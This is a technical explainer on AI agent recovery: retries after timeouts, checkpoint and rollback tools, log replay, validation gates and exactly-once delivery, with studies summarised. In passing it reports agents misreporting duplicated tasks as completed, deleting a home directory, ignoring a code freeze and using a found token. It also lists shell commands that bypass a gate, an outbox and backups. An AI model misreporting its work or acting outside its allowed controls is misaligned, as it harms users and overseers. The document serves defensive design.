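Sah and colleagues also tried a method that checks for the effect before resending. They added it after the main study, so it wasn't part of the planned comparison. On four workflows with the commercial models, it recovered from a lost reply in 75% of trials, compared with 43% for plain resending.

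In another set of trials, which covered all 12 workflows, the method recovered every time the agent could do the task. But in seven of the workflows, the agent had no way to check whether the service had acted, so the method didn't resend. This was always right in these trials because the service had always acted. An agent that doesn't know whether the service acted can't assume that not resending is right.

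Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. When it came before the service had done anything, all the methods recovered in 77% to 79% of trials. When it interrupted a job with several parts, resending never worked, with or without a key, and checking first worked in only one of the four workflows tested. In that workflow, the agent was replacing a running service, found that the new version was already up, and switched the traffic to it. In a Git workflow, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked every later attempt. The agent needed permission to remove the file, which a better check would not have provided.

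A check also has to cover the whole result. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* gives the example of an invoice row that exists but lacks some of its fields. A check that only tested whether the row exists would pass it.

### The quote email times out

Suppose the agent asks the mail service to send the quote at 10:00:00, and the call times out at 10:00:30. The mail service accepts no keys, which leaves the agent three options:

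| What happened | Resend at once | Check the Sent folder, resend if it's empty | Stop and ask someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request was lost | One email | One email | One email, but late |
| The email went out and the reply was lost | Two emails | One email, or two if the folder is out of date | One email, if the person can find out |
| The request is still on its way | Two emails | Two emails, unless the agent waits long enough | One email, if the person can find out |

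**Resending** is right only in the first row. Many programs that connect to outside services also retry failed requests automatically, so a resend can happen without the agent's knowledge. When Li added automatic retries, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Restoring a checkpoint from before the call can also resend the email.

Checking the Sent folder before resending an email works if the folder is up to date and the original request isn't still on its way. In Li's simulated mail service, a search of the folder misses anything sent in the last two minutes. Suppose an agent gets an error at 10:00:30, waits two minutes and then searches. If the original request reached the mail service at 10:01:30, the email won't appear in the search until 10:03:30, so the agent finds nothing and sends a second copy. Li found 123 episodes in which the request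 was delayed and an agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all 123 ended in a duplicate.

To be safe, the agent has to wait for the longest possible delivery delay plus the two minutes, counted from when it sent the request. If every request arrives within 90 seconds, 10:03:30 is late enough for one sent at 10:00:00. In Li's tests, software that waited long enough reached 99%, but few services publish a maximum delivery delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, allowing an hour for delivery gave 84% and made the average episode last 50 minutes. With keys on every request, agents reached 92% in under a minute.

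**Stopping to ask** lets an agent avoid guessing whether an action went through. When a service offered no way to check, the strongest models stopped to ask in 87% of episodes and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could check, they usually trusted what they found and duplicated the action in about 30%, so an out-of-date Sent folder may be worse than no Sent folder. Reassurance can also increase duplicates. When Li's software told GPT-6 Sol that the software would verify before any identical retry, the model asked for help less often, and its duplicates after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

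The person in Li's simulation could look up what had happened, and answered within 15 minutes. A sales manager who opens the same Sent folder at 10:02 knows no more than the agent. But the manager can phone the customer or ask the mail server's administrator to check the log.

If nobody can find out whether the first email went out, the choice depends on the expected cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that it went out, *d* the cost of a duplicate and *m* the cost of a missing quote. Resending is better when *p* × *d* is less than (1 − *p*) × *m*. If a missing quote would cost the company ten times as much as a duplicate, it should resend unless *p* is above about 91%. It should usually wait before retrying a payment of $1,761.30, because a duplicate takes the money twice and a delay may cost nothing.

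A second copy of the quote does little harm if it has the same text and quote number as the first, since the customer can see that it's a repeat. The software should therefore resend the saved text, because an agent writing the quote again might change the wording and leave the customer with two different offers.

Until someone establishes what happened, the task's record should list the outcome as unknown. The procedure in *Verified Tool Calls* allows a check to return "unknown", but if it runs out of attempts without a clear result, it returns "failure". An agent that read this later would have good reason to send the quote again. Li's agents made the opposite mistake and usually reported duplicated tasks as completed. In 80% of the episodes with a duplicate, they also listed nothing as uncertain, although the final report had a place to do so.

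## What do today's agent tools save, and what breaks when they restore it?

Suppose an agent raises the prices in the database, refreshes the quote workbook with a script and emails the quote. The user then notices a mistake and clicks Restore. Some tools return the workbook to its old contents, while others erase the agent's memory of what it did but leave the workbook unchanged. Restore usually leaves the new prices in the database, and it never recalls the email.

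*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 systems that can return an agent to an earlier point, and finds three common choices of what to save and restore. Frameworks for building agents, such as LangGraph, save the agent's workflow: its messages, its intermediate results and the steps it still has to run. Coding agents such as Cline save the files in the user's project. Sandbox services such as E2B save a whole machine, including its memory and running programs.

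### Eleven tools compared

LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) are frameworks for building agents. Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Gemini CLI and Codex are coding agents. Hermes is a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, Replit builds and hosts applications, and E2B rents out sandboxes.

The table draws on Wu and colleagues' review and the tool makers' documentation: LangChain's *Persistence* for LangGraph, Google's *Resume stopped agents* and *Rewind sessions for agents* for ADK, Google's *Checkpointing* for Gemini CLI, Cline's *Checkpoints*, Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, and help pages from Anthropic, CrewAI, Cursor and E2B. The Codex row relies on Vaughan's *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (2026).

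| Tool | What it saves | When | What it leaves out | Does it restore files and conversation together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Workflow state | After every step, if the developer turns saving on | Files, running programs, outside services | No, it doesn't save files |
| CrewAI | Workflow state, agent memory, finished results | After every completed task, if the developer turns saving on | Files, outside services, some checks and callbacks | No, it doesn't save files |
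| Google ADK | A session's state, stored files and tool results | As the agent works | State shared between sessions, outside services | Yes, for files stored in the session |
| Claude Code | Files it edits with its own tools, conversation | Before every user prompt | Changes by shell commands, most subagents' edits, linked files | The user chooses |
| Cursor | The agent's changes to code (as of July 2025) | Automatically | The user's own edits | Not specified |
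| Cline | All project files, conversation | After every file edit or command | Running programs, databases, outside services | The user chooses |
| Gemini CLI | Project files, conversation, the next tool call | Before every file edit the user approves, but off by default | Running programs, databases, outside services | Yes |
| Codex | Nothing, as of April 2026 | Never | Everything, unless the user saves it in Git | No |
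| Hermes | Project files | Before file edits and some destructive commands, but off by default | Files over 10 MB, folders with more than 50,000 files, containers | Partly: it restores the files and drops the last turn of conversation |
| Replit | Files, packages, conversation, development database | At milestones, such as a finished feature | Live database, outside services | Yes, with the development database as an option |
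| E2B | The sandbox's files, memory and running programs | When the developer's code asks for it | Everything outside the sandbox | Yes, if the agent runs inside the sandbox |

None of these checkpoint systems holds back emails and other external effects until the whole task has passed its checks. Several of the tools instead prompt the user to approve individual calls.

Codex relies more on limiting damage in advance. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, it runs with network access off by default, and on the user's own computer it can typically change only the current workspace. It couldn't email the quote unless someone had allowed it to. Codex once had an experimental undo command, but Vaughan reports that it caused more problems than it solved and was removed. Users have asked for a command that rewinds files and conversation together. In the meantime, Vaughan advises using Git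 deliberately.

Cursor's page is old, but the company again described checkpoints as local and separate from Git in 2026. It did so in a reply to Razumovskiy in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a forum thread about lost changes.

### Gaps inside the boundary

Several coding tools can fail to undo changes made by shell commands. The `rm -rf` that wiped a user's home directory was one such command. Suppose the agent refreshes the workbook by running `python refresh_quote.py`. Claude Code doesn't track changes made by shell commands, so rewinding would leave the new workbook in place. Hermes saves the project before certain commands, such as `rm` and `sed -i`, but not before running a Python script, so its latest checkpoint may be an older one. Cline saves the project after every command, so it could return to the checkpoint just before the script ran.

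Hermes's rollback also keeps, by default, any file the user has edited by hand. It identifies these files by comparing their contents with what its own editing tools last wrote. A file that Hermes changed with `sed -i` would also differ from what those tools last wrote, so a default rollback would apparently treat the agent's change as the user's and keep it. The `--all` option restores everything, including files the user edited.

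Restoring only some of the saved state can also break things. Replit's rollback doesn't restore the database unless the user selects it. If the agent has renamed a database column from `price` to `unit_price` and changed the code to match, rolling back only the code leaves a program that queries a column that no longer exists. Replit's live database needs a separate point-in-time restore, which has the problems with lost orders described earlier.

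CrewAI can lose a check when it restores a run. Developers can write its checks, called guardrails, as text or as functions, but CrewAI saves only the text ones. If a company has written its test for a total of $51,500 as a function, the test won't run after a restore unless the developer attaches it again. CrewAI warns about this when it writes the checkpoint, but the person restoring the run may not have seen the warning.

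When a save fails, CrewAI's automatic checkpoints, Hermes and the coding agent OpenCode all let the agent carry on. Write-ahead logging stops a database from going ahead with a change it has failed to log. ADK's rewind isn't atomic, because it updates the session's state, stored files and log separately. Google therefore advises against rewinding an active session.

The tools also delete old checkpoints. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project.

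Cline's Restore button can undo an agent's changes to project files, but not its changes to a remote database. If an automatically approved command raises 1,000 prices in that database, restoring a checkpoint leaves the new prices in place. Cline presents checkpoints as a reason to let the agent work without asking for approval, since "The cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero", but that is a fair description only for mistakes in project files.

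### Resuming by replaying a log

Another way to recover is to record what happened and run the program again. Temporal, DBOS and Restate are durable-execution engines, which do this for long-running programs and now connect to agent frameworks. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The program asks for a step, such as a model call or an email. The engine runs the step and writes its result to a log.
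2. If the program crashes, the engine starts it again from the beginning.
3. When the program asks for a step that already has a result in the log, the engine returns that result without running the step.
4. When the program reaches a step with no result, the engine runs it and the job continues as normal.

In the price job, the log might hold the result of the price update and the model's finished text for the email. After a crash, the program would read both from the log, skip the price update and send the email with the saved text.

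Replay depends on the program requesting the same steps in the same order each time. A model can give different answers to the same question, but this does no harm if the engine has recorded the first answer. The code around the model can still cause a mismatch. If it chooses a discount by the time of day, for example, a run that began at 4:55 p.m. and restarted at 5:05 could take a different path from the one in the log. Temporal's *Google ADK integration* therefore gives the agent's program a clock and identifiers that have the same values on every replay. Editing the program between the crash and the restart can cause the same problem, and Google warns against changing a stopped ADK workflow before resuming it.

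Every effect must also go through a recorded step. If the program sends an email directly, the engine has no recorded result to return on replay, so the email goes out again.

The remaining weakness is a crash in the middle of a step. Like an outbox relay, the program can crash after emailing the quote but before logging the result, and the engine then runs the step again. Google's *DBOS plugin for ADK* promises recovery "without losing progress or duplicating side effects". This can be true of steps whose results are in the log, but avoiding a duplicate email would still require a mail service that accepts idempotency keys.

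Agent frameworks leave more of this to the developer. Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* argues that the frameworks' checkpoints recover completed work and little else. Restate sells an alternative, but the frameworks' documentation partly supports the argument. If an agent built with Google's ADK finishes tools A and B and fails during C, ADK reuses the first two results and runs C again. Google says tools run at least once and possibly more than once, and leaves it to the developer to prevent repeated actions, such as a second purchase. LlamaIndex's *Durable workflows* describes the same rule for its framework.

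LangGraph divides a workflow into nodes, each of which may do several things. LangChain's *Durable execution* explains that a resumed run starts at the beginning of the node where it stopped. If a node emails a quote and then crashes before adding a line to the sales log, resuming the run sends the email again. The same can happen if the node pauses after sending the email to ask a person a question. To prevent this, the developer can wrap the email in what LangGraph calls a task. Once the task has finished and LangGraph has saved its result, a resumed run reads that result instead of sending the email again.

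Developers also choose how promptly LangGraph saves:

| Mode | When LangGraph saves | What a crash can cost |
|---|---|---|
| `exit` | When the run ends or pauses for a person | Everything since the run started or last resumed |
| `async` | While the next step is running | Possibly the latest checkpoint |
| `sync` | Before the next step starts | The step in progress |

An agent that sends emails or payments should use `sync`, because the others may let it repeat an action it has already finished. The developer also has to choose where to store the checkpoints. LangChain's introductory examples keep them in memory, so they disappear when the program restarts.

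### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

A restore can cause trouble even when the tool brings back everything it saved. In Wu and colleagues' model, the result combines three parts:

restored state = (saved parts at the checkpoint, unsaved parts as they happen to be, the outside world as it is now)

These parts can come from three different times. Wu and colleagues argue that an agent can continue safely only if the facts, decisions and effects it relies on could all have come from a single run with no restore. They call this execution continuity and describe five conditions that break it.

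**Missing state.** An agent checks a deployment manifest, a file that describes how to install software, and records that it is valid. The checkpoint includes this record but not the manifest. After a crash, the system rebuilds the workspace from its original template, and the agent may deploy a manifest that nobody has checked. In this example, the restored manifest is older than the checkpoint. State missing from a checkpoint can also be newer than the checkpoint, if a program outside it keeps running during the restore.

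Restoring files and conversation from different times can leave an agent in an inconsistent state. Suppose an agent repairs a vulnerable file, tests it and records that the tests passed. Someone then restores the files from before the repair and the conversation from after the tests. Both copies are accurate, but the tests never passed on the restored files, and the agent may submit the vulnerable version. To avoid this, a checkpoint that includes a result must also include the changes that led to it.

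A checkpoint can become outdated when the world outside it changes. For example, a checkpoint might contain a list of current employees who are allowed to receive sensitive documents. If one of them leaves the company, restoring the checkpoint brings back the old list, and the agent may send the next document to a former employee.

**Replay can change the outcome.** Suppose an agent runs a random selection of tests before releasing software. One test finds a defect, but the agent crashes before recording the result. After the restore, it draws a different selection, which misses the defect, and releases the software. More restores make this more likely. If each selection has an 80% chance of finding the defect, one attempt misses it 20% of the time. With three attempts, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

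A restored agent may have no record of something it did before a crash. Suppose an agent requests a new credential from a cloud service and crashes before recording the credential's identifier. After the restore, it requests another and receives a second credential. It then manages only the second one, while the first stays active and untracked.

The price job could run into all five:

| Condition | In the price job | Remedy |
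|---|---|---|
| Missing state | The agent's notes say it has refreshed the workbook, but the sandbox restarts with the old one | Save the workbook too, or check it again after a restore |
| Inconsistent state | The user restores the files but keeps the conversation in which the agent refreshed them | Restore both from the same moment |
| Changed outside world | A colleague has changed the customer's discount since the checkpoint | Read the discount again before using it |
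| Different outcome | A manager approved one email, and the restored agent writes another | Tie the approval to the exact text |
| Forgotten effect | The customer has the quote, but the restored agent hasn't recorded sending it | Keep a record of sent emails outside the checkpoint, and use idempotency keys |

Wu and colleagues also recommend recording specific values. They found 1,357 references in the agents' saved state that depended on outside context, such as "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). An agent that writes "use the current price list" in its notes may use a different list if someone restores the notes a week later. The note "use price list version 7" would still refer to the same list, and the agent could check whether that version is still in force.

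### How often the five conditions occurred

Research on agents' stored state has paid little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 provided a way to roll back decisions affected by that information, and none reported how often recovery worked after corruption or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback, so the low count probably isn't due to where they looked. They treat the count as a rough estimate, though, and it covers research on persistent state rather than the products in the table above.

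Wu and colleagues tested five of those products. They ran 347 tasks in each, for a total of 1,735 runs, all with the model DeepSeek-v4. The tasks came from two benchmarks and included software engineering, database queries and chores in a simulated household. For each run, the researchers restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the product's own mechanism and looked for the five conditions. To check whether outcomes differed, they replayed the rest of the run three times.

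This table gives the share of runs in which each condition occurred:

| Condition | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67% |
| Inconsistent state | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Changed outside world | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11% |
| Different outcome on replay | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 68% |
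| Forgotten effect | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2% |

LangGraph and CrewAI save only their own workflow state. What they saved was consistent but often lacked something the task needed. Hermes and Cline also save project files, which made some of these gaps smaller, but in about 70% of runs the restored files and conversation came from different points in time. Cline lets the user restore either one without the other, and Hermes drops only the latest turn of conversation, however far back it restores the files.

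E2B avoided both problems because its full snapshots capture the sandbox's files and memory together. E2B's *Filesystem only snapshots* describes a lighter option that saves only the files and restarts the sandbox, which loses the running programs.

CrewAI's 0% for a changed outside world reflects when its checkpoints were saved, not any protection against such changes. According to Wu and colleagues, they came from the start of the task, before the agent had relied on anything outside. Restoring such an early checkpoint also means repeating more work.

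Wu and colleagues counted a difference if the affected state could change the task's result or make it fail, so the percentages aren't rates of harm. They may also have counted a different outcome when an agent solved the same problem in another acceptable way on replay. They chose checkpoints at random, whereas a user would normally pick one for a reason. The table also doesn't rank the products by security, because each product saved on its own schedule, except E2B, for which the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call.

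Still, the conditions can do real damage. The researchers tested 30 of the cases they had found, and an attacker who controlled part of the agent's instructions could exploit all 30. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the checkpoint, so checking that it is genuine isn't enough. The agent also has to recheck whatever an approval or a test result depends on.

Forgotten effects were rare mainly because few of the tasks used outside services. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They interrupted each workflow between the external action and the checkpoint that recorded it, and tried both orders:

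- When the agent acted first and saved afterwards, 90 of the 96 recoveries failed. The action had happened but the agent had no record of it, so it could act again.
- When the agent saved first and acted afterwards, 93 failed. The record said the action was complete, so the agent could skip something it had never done.

These failure rates are for an interruption at the worst possible moment, which would be much less common in ordinary use. But they show that changing the order only determines whether an interruption might leave the customer with two quotes or none.

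### When the restored agent rewrites its request

After a restore to a point before the model wrote the quote email, the model has to write it again. As with a retry, the wording may change, and a service that detects duplicates by their text will then treat the second email as new. Any reference number the model makes up will probably change too.

Replaying a log avoids this after a crash if the model's reply is already in the log. It doesn't help if the user deliberately returns to a point before the reply. LangChain's *Use time travel* explains that LangGraph then reruns all the later steps, including model calls and requests to outside services, and that the results may differ.

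*ACRFence* tested the problem with Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The bank recognised a repeated transfer by its reference number, which the agent generated at random after the checkpoint. After a restore, the agent generated a new number that the bank couldn't match to the first transfer, so duplicates were almost certain in this setup. The bank carried out the transfer twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. The test is good evidence of how the failure works, but it doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

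The simplest remedy is to create the reference number before the checkpoint and save it in the checkpoint, outside the model's control. The restored agent would then send the old number with its new request. If the request's content had changed, the agent would get an error under the draft standard for idempotency keys, which is safer than a second transfer.

Restoring a checkpoint can also give an agent back a single-use approval, such as a token from a manager, that it has already used. In a small test, a service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used tokens always refused it. The service has to store this list itself, because restoring the checkpoint would also restore an earlier version of any list saved inside it.

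*ACRFence* also collected problem reports for 12 agent frameworks and products, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Google ADK, Claude Code and Cursor. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Users reported that CrewAI sent duplicate emails, LangGraph repeated tool calls when it resumed, and the automation tool n8n charged customers more than once. Some of the reports concern ordinary retries rather than restores, and a failure rate can't be calculated from complaints alone. The survey dates from March 2026, so some of these bugs may have been fixed, but Google's current documentation still tells developers to handle repeated tool calls themselves.

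The remedy that *ACRFence* proposes is a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small model compares each new call with the log and does one of three things:

- If the new call means the same as an old one, the program returns the old result and doesn't contact the service. This is a replay.
- If the meaning has changed, perhaps because the email now goes to another customer, the program blocks the call and shows the earlier one. To continue, the user or agent has to start a new branch explicitly. This is a fork.
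- If the call would reuse a spent approval, the program tells the agent before it tries.

An ordinary log replay would treat any departure from the log as an error. The fork lets users go back and have the agent do something else. It also makes them acknowledge that the first email has gone out, so the new branch can begin with a correction rather than a second, unexplained quote.

*ACRFence* describes this design but doesn't implement it, so nobody has measured how often the small model would be wrong. The model would have to treat two emails as the same if only the timestamp or the warmth of the greeting changed, but as different if the price changed. If the first email quoted $1,716.30 by mistake and the restored agent wrote the correct $1,761.30, a model that missed the swapped digits would return the old result. The agent would then continue as if it had sent the right quote, but the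 customer would still have the wrong one.

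## What can be guaranteed, and on what assumptions?

A guarantee means that a particular bad result cannot happen as long as certain assumptions hold. A database that refuses two rows with the same quote number offers one, however confused the agent is. The small model in *ACRFence*, which judges whether a restored agent's email repeats an earlier one, would sometimes be wrong, so it only makes repeated emails less common. Both are useful, but developers describe both with words such as "atomic" and "ACID", so it's worth checking which one a tool provides.

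### A gate that doesn't trust the model

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) is based on the rule that "A proposal is not truth". In this system, a model can only propose changes. Ordinary code, called the gate, checks each proposal against the current records and against constraints declared in advance. If the proposal passes, the gate adds it to a log, which determines the current state. Otherwise, the gate records why it refused.

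In their example, a model replans a family's Thanksgiving after the father's flight is delayed. The new plan looks valid, but it assumes empty roads during rush hour and leaves out picking up Grandma. The gate rejects it because the drive would take too long and because a new plan can't silently drop a pickup the family has already committed to.

Chang and Geng prove four theorems about the gate, and three of them bear directly on the price job.

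The main theorem is that no model can commit a change that breaks the constraints. It assumes that models can only make proposals, that only the gate can add to the log, and that the gate applies the constraints correctly. The log starts out valid and each addition keeps it valid, so it stays valid whether the model is careful, careless or malicious. The theorem doesn't cover errors that the constraints don't check for. For example, if the constraints check only the row count and the total, the gate will admit swapped prices.

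Another theorem covers agents that work at the same time. Each agent declares the scope of its proposal, meaning the records over which it could conflict with other proposals. When scopes conflict, the gate processes the proposals in turn or refuses one, so the result is the same as if the agents had worked one after the other. This guarantee fails if a declaration is incomplete. Suppose an agent preparing a quote declares the price table but not the customer discount that it also read. If a colleague then changes the discount, the gate cannot detect the conflict and does not stop the outdated quote.

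The third theorem is that a repair can't succeed just by hiding the problem. An agent whose total is wrong might propose deleting the old prices that reveal the error. The gate rejects such a repair unless the evidence stays available or it can verify that the total is now right. The gate could still admit a useless repair that leaves the evidence alone.

### What the gate's tests add

Chang and Geng tested the separation between the model and the gate by submitting 60 scripted proposals that imitated six kinds of proposer. The gate admitted eight of ten proposals from the best kind and one of ten from a hostile kind, and none of the admitted proposals broke a constraint. The quality of the proposer affected how much work got done, but not whether the constraints held. In a later trial, the gate admitted 24 of the 40 repairs that four real models proposed to plans already under way, again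 with no invalid commits.

They also ran four jobs on Temporal, a durable-execution engine, with conventional checks on form, duplicates and permitted steps. Three of the jobs contained deeper faults: an outdated plan, a repair that destroyed its own evidence, and a cancellation that left a dependent record behind. The gate stopped all three jobs, while the conventional checks let them through.

Chang and Geng chose both the constraints and the faults, so these results mainly confirm that the code does what the theorems require. The results don't show how many of a real company's mistakes its constraints would cover.

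The gate lowered throughput by 5.2% to 6.6% in a local test. Writing the constraints will probably be a bigger burden than this slowdown. Chang and Geng point out that software can derive many of them from information the application already has, such as the permitted stages of an order, and that only business rules need handwritten code. But the rule that would catch swapped prices, which requires every new price to be 1.03 times the old one, is a business rule, so someone would have to write it by hand.

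Mnemosyne also limits how many rounds each repair may take and how much it may change. If a repair exceeds either limit, the system returns to the last restore point. If a new failure occurs during a repair, the system adds it to the list of unsolved problems and starts the repair again. With at most *K* rounds per repair, *F* failures therefore take at most *F* × *K* rounds. This guarantees that the repair will end, though possibly without a solution.

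### When "ACID" means better results

Sun and colleagues, who rework the four database properties for agents, built a data-analysis agent called ACID-Agent. They put the word "semantic" in front of each property, which changes what it promises:

| Property | In a database | In ACID-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All 1,000 prices change or none does | A step's results count only after validation |
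| Consistency | The data meets written invariants | The result fits the task and the evidence |
| Isolation | Nobody sees unfinished changes | Failed attempts stay out of later work, and agents don't interfere in ways that spoil the result |
| Durability | Committed data survives failures | Results, evidence and history outlast the conversation |

At each step the agent explores the data without changing it, writes and runs code, and validates the result. To validate, it checks for execution errors, uses a model to review the work, and compares confidence scores. If any of these checks finds a problem, the agent discards the attempt and retries up to twice.

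The confidence score comes from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and measures how likely that model finds a piece of text:

confidence = exp(average of log *p* over the tokens)

Here *p* is the probability of each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a line of code has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 when the small model also has the agent's notes from exploring the data. The score is about 0.76. Without the notes, the probabilities might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of about 0.18. The large gap suggests the code depends on what the agent found. A small gap triggers a retry.

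This comparison can't establish that the code is right. If the agent's notes wrongly record a request for a 30% rise, code that multiplies by 1.30 becomes more likely, so it gets a good score even though it is wrong.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model. Sun and colleagues report this difference of 10.6 percentage points as a 10.6% improvement. With GLM-5.2, a stronger model, the gain was only 3.2 points, and the average cost rose from $0.12 to $0.61.

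The design seems to account for some of ACID-Agent's performance. On the benchmark's environmental tasks, its score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could affect later work. Running Claude Code three times and taking the majority answer scored 75.2% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens as ACID-Agent.

None of this guarantees correct answers. The agent scored 74.6%, missing about a quarter of the marks, so wrong answers passed validation or it ran out of attempts. Its scores on the environmental tasks also varied between runs, typically by 18.6 points, compared with 30.9 for Claude Code. Ordinary software can reliably discard an attempt that has failed validation, but a model's judgement helps decide which attempts fail. Sun and colleagues don't state any conditions that would ensure wrong answers are always rejected.

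A company could combine the two designs, using ACID-Agent's methods to improve the proposals and a gate to enforce the rules. In Mnemosyne, a model's opinion of its own work can count as evidence but can't admit a change.

### The assumptions that carry the weight

Mohammadi and colleagues list three assumptions behind Atomix, the system that holds emails back until earlier work has finished. Every tool call with an effect must go through an adapter, a small program that connects the tool to Atomix. The adapters must correctly label the resources, effect classes, compensations and idempotency keys. The orchestrator must move each resource's frontier forward only when earlier work on that resource is complete.

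They then broke the second and third assumptions on purpose, with 200 trials for each mistake:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| The adapter lists too many resources | No errors, but such labels can make agents wait unnecessarily |
| The adapter lists too few resources | 66 violations of the task's rules |
| The adapter gives an effect the wrong class | 17 irreversible effects escaped |
| The adapter has no compensation | 35 effects escaped, with an alert |
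| The frontier moves too early | All 200 trials committed out of order |
| The frontier never moves | All 200 trials got stuck, with no errors |

A programmer who is unsure about a tool should list more resources and treat its effects as irreversible, because an overly broad label causes delays, whereas one that is too narrow allows errors.

Labels can also fail when one resource has two names, as with `/c/Users/` and `C:\Users\` in the case of the deleted home directory. When the researchers compared names as plain text, the software missed 12 of 28 conflicts. It caught all 28 when they converted the names to a standard form before comparing them.

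Recovery also assumes that the agent has no permission to delete or alter the backups and logs, an assumption that failed at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. Mnemosyne's log could have the same weakness. Chang and Geng call it "logically append-only", which means that the software only adds to it, but anyone with the database administrator's password could still delete rows. When Mnemosyne replays the log, it checks that each record starts from the state in which the previous one ended. This check would reveal a gap in the middle, but it would miss the deletion of the latest records because the remaining ones would still fit together.

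### One command outside the controlled path

Suppose a company has a gate for its price table, an outbox for its emails, and nightly backups. It also gives the agent an ordinary shell with the company's passwords. One command is then enough to break each guarantee:

| Guarantee | Command | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Only admitted changes reach the price table | `psql -c "UPDATE products SET price = price * 1.3"` | The total becomes $65,000, and the gate's log has no record of the change |
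| Atomix starts again if something it read has changed | The same command, while another agent is preparing a quote | Atomix's version number stays the same, so it accepts a quote based on the old price |
| Emails wait until the task has passed its checks | A `curl` request to the mail service | The customer gets the quote at once, and may get another from the outbox later |
| A repair can't remove the evidence | `psql -c "DROP TABLE price_history"` | The row-by-row price check has nothing to compare |
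| A rollback brings back the old state | `rm -rf /backups` | There is nothing to restore |

Even an agent with no hostile intent might use `psql` because the approved tool returned an error and the shell was the quickest way to finish the job.

The agent's access should be removed, because it may ignore an instruction to avoid such commands, as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze. The shell should run in a sandbox with no outside network connection and no passwords, so that only the gate can reach the database and only the outbox can reach the mail service. Passwords and tokens should also be kept out of other files the agent can read, since the agent at PocketOS found its token in one. Before relying on a guarantee, someone should try commands like these from the agent's shell, using test data, and confirm that each one fails.

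Chang and Geng call this assumption gate closure. They tested their software for ways around the gate but haven't formally proved that there are none.

### Output that nobody can take back

Even a system with no gaps in its controls can't recall an email it has sent. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, give the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has dispensed. Before a system releases any output, it must therefore guarantee that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem, which they credit to Strom and Yemini (1985).

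Suppose the agent emails a customer a quote for $1,761.30, and then its computer crashes. The last checkpoint dates from before the agent wrote the quote, so after the restart the agent prepares it again. By then a colleague has raised the customer's discount from 5% to 6%, and the new quote is for $1,742.76. The customer still has the first quote, but the company's system has no record of it.

To prevent this, the software must save the prices, the discount and the model's finished text before it releases the email. After a crash, it can then replay them and return to the state it was in when it emailed the $1,761.30 figure. It must also save any outside input, such as a customer's reply, because it can't ask the customer to resend it after every crash.

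Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes how to do this without stopping all work while the log catches up. Programs exchange messages freely, and each message carries a record of the earlier messages it depends on. If one program fails, the others use these records to undo whatever depended on lost work. A message to the outside world must wait until everything it depends on is saved in the log. A team of agents could likewise discuss a quote before the log was complete, as long as they waited for the log before emailing the customer.

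This approach requires the software to log every unpredictable event, including every reply from a model. It also protects only against crashes. If the agent mistakenly quotes a 30% price rise and the software then crashes, the software can recover its earlier state, but the mistake will still be there.

A transaction with two irreversible effects can also end with only one of them carried out. If the agent has to email the customer and order stock from a supplier, Atomix releases one effect after the other, so the email may go out and the order then fail permanently. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no software above the tools can prevent this, because prevention would require both services to support a shared commit procedure. Atomix can only retry a limited number of times and then record which effect went out and which didn't.

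### Why "exactly once" needs the receiver

When the quote email timed out in the earlier example, the agent couldn't tell whether the request or the reply was lost. It has the same information in both cases, so any rule it follows leads to the same action in both. Resending will therefore sometimes duplicate the email, and never resending will sometimes lose it. A more capable model would have the same problem, because whether the request arrived is recorded only at the other end of the connection.

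Extra confirmations don't help either. The agent could confirm that it received the service's reply, but that confirmation could also get lost, and so could a confirmation of the confirmation. However many messages the agent and the service exchange, whoever sends the last one can't know whether it arrived.

A sender working alone can therefore promise "at most once", by never resending, or "at least once", by resending until it gets a reply. Mohammadi and colleagues' crash tests show that under "at most once" an effect may never happen. They stopped Atomix 50 times at each of four points around an effect. No effect happened twice, but in the 100 trials where the crash came before the effect, it never happened. These tests covered a single process, and the researchers don't claim the same protection across several machines.

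"Exactly once" requires the receiver to recognise repeats, usually with an idempotency key. In UndoBench, duplicates disappeared when every service honoured these keys. The service must save the key in the same transaction as the effect. If it charges a card and crashes before saving the key, a retry will charge the card again. It must also keep the key for as long as anyone might retry. If it passes the request to another service, as mail servers do, the same problem arises between those two services.

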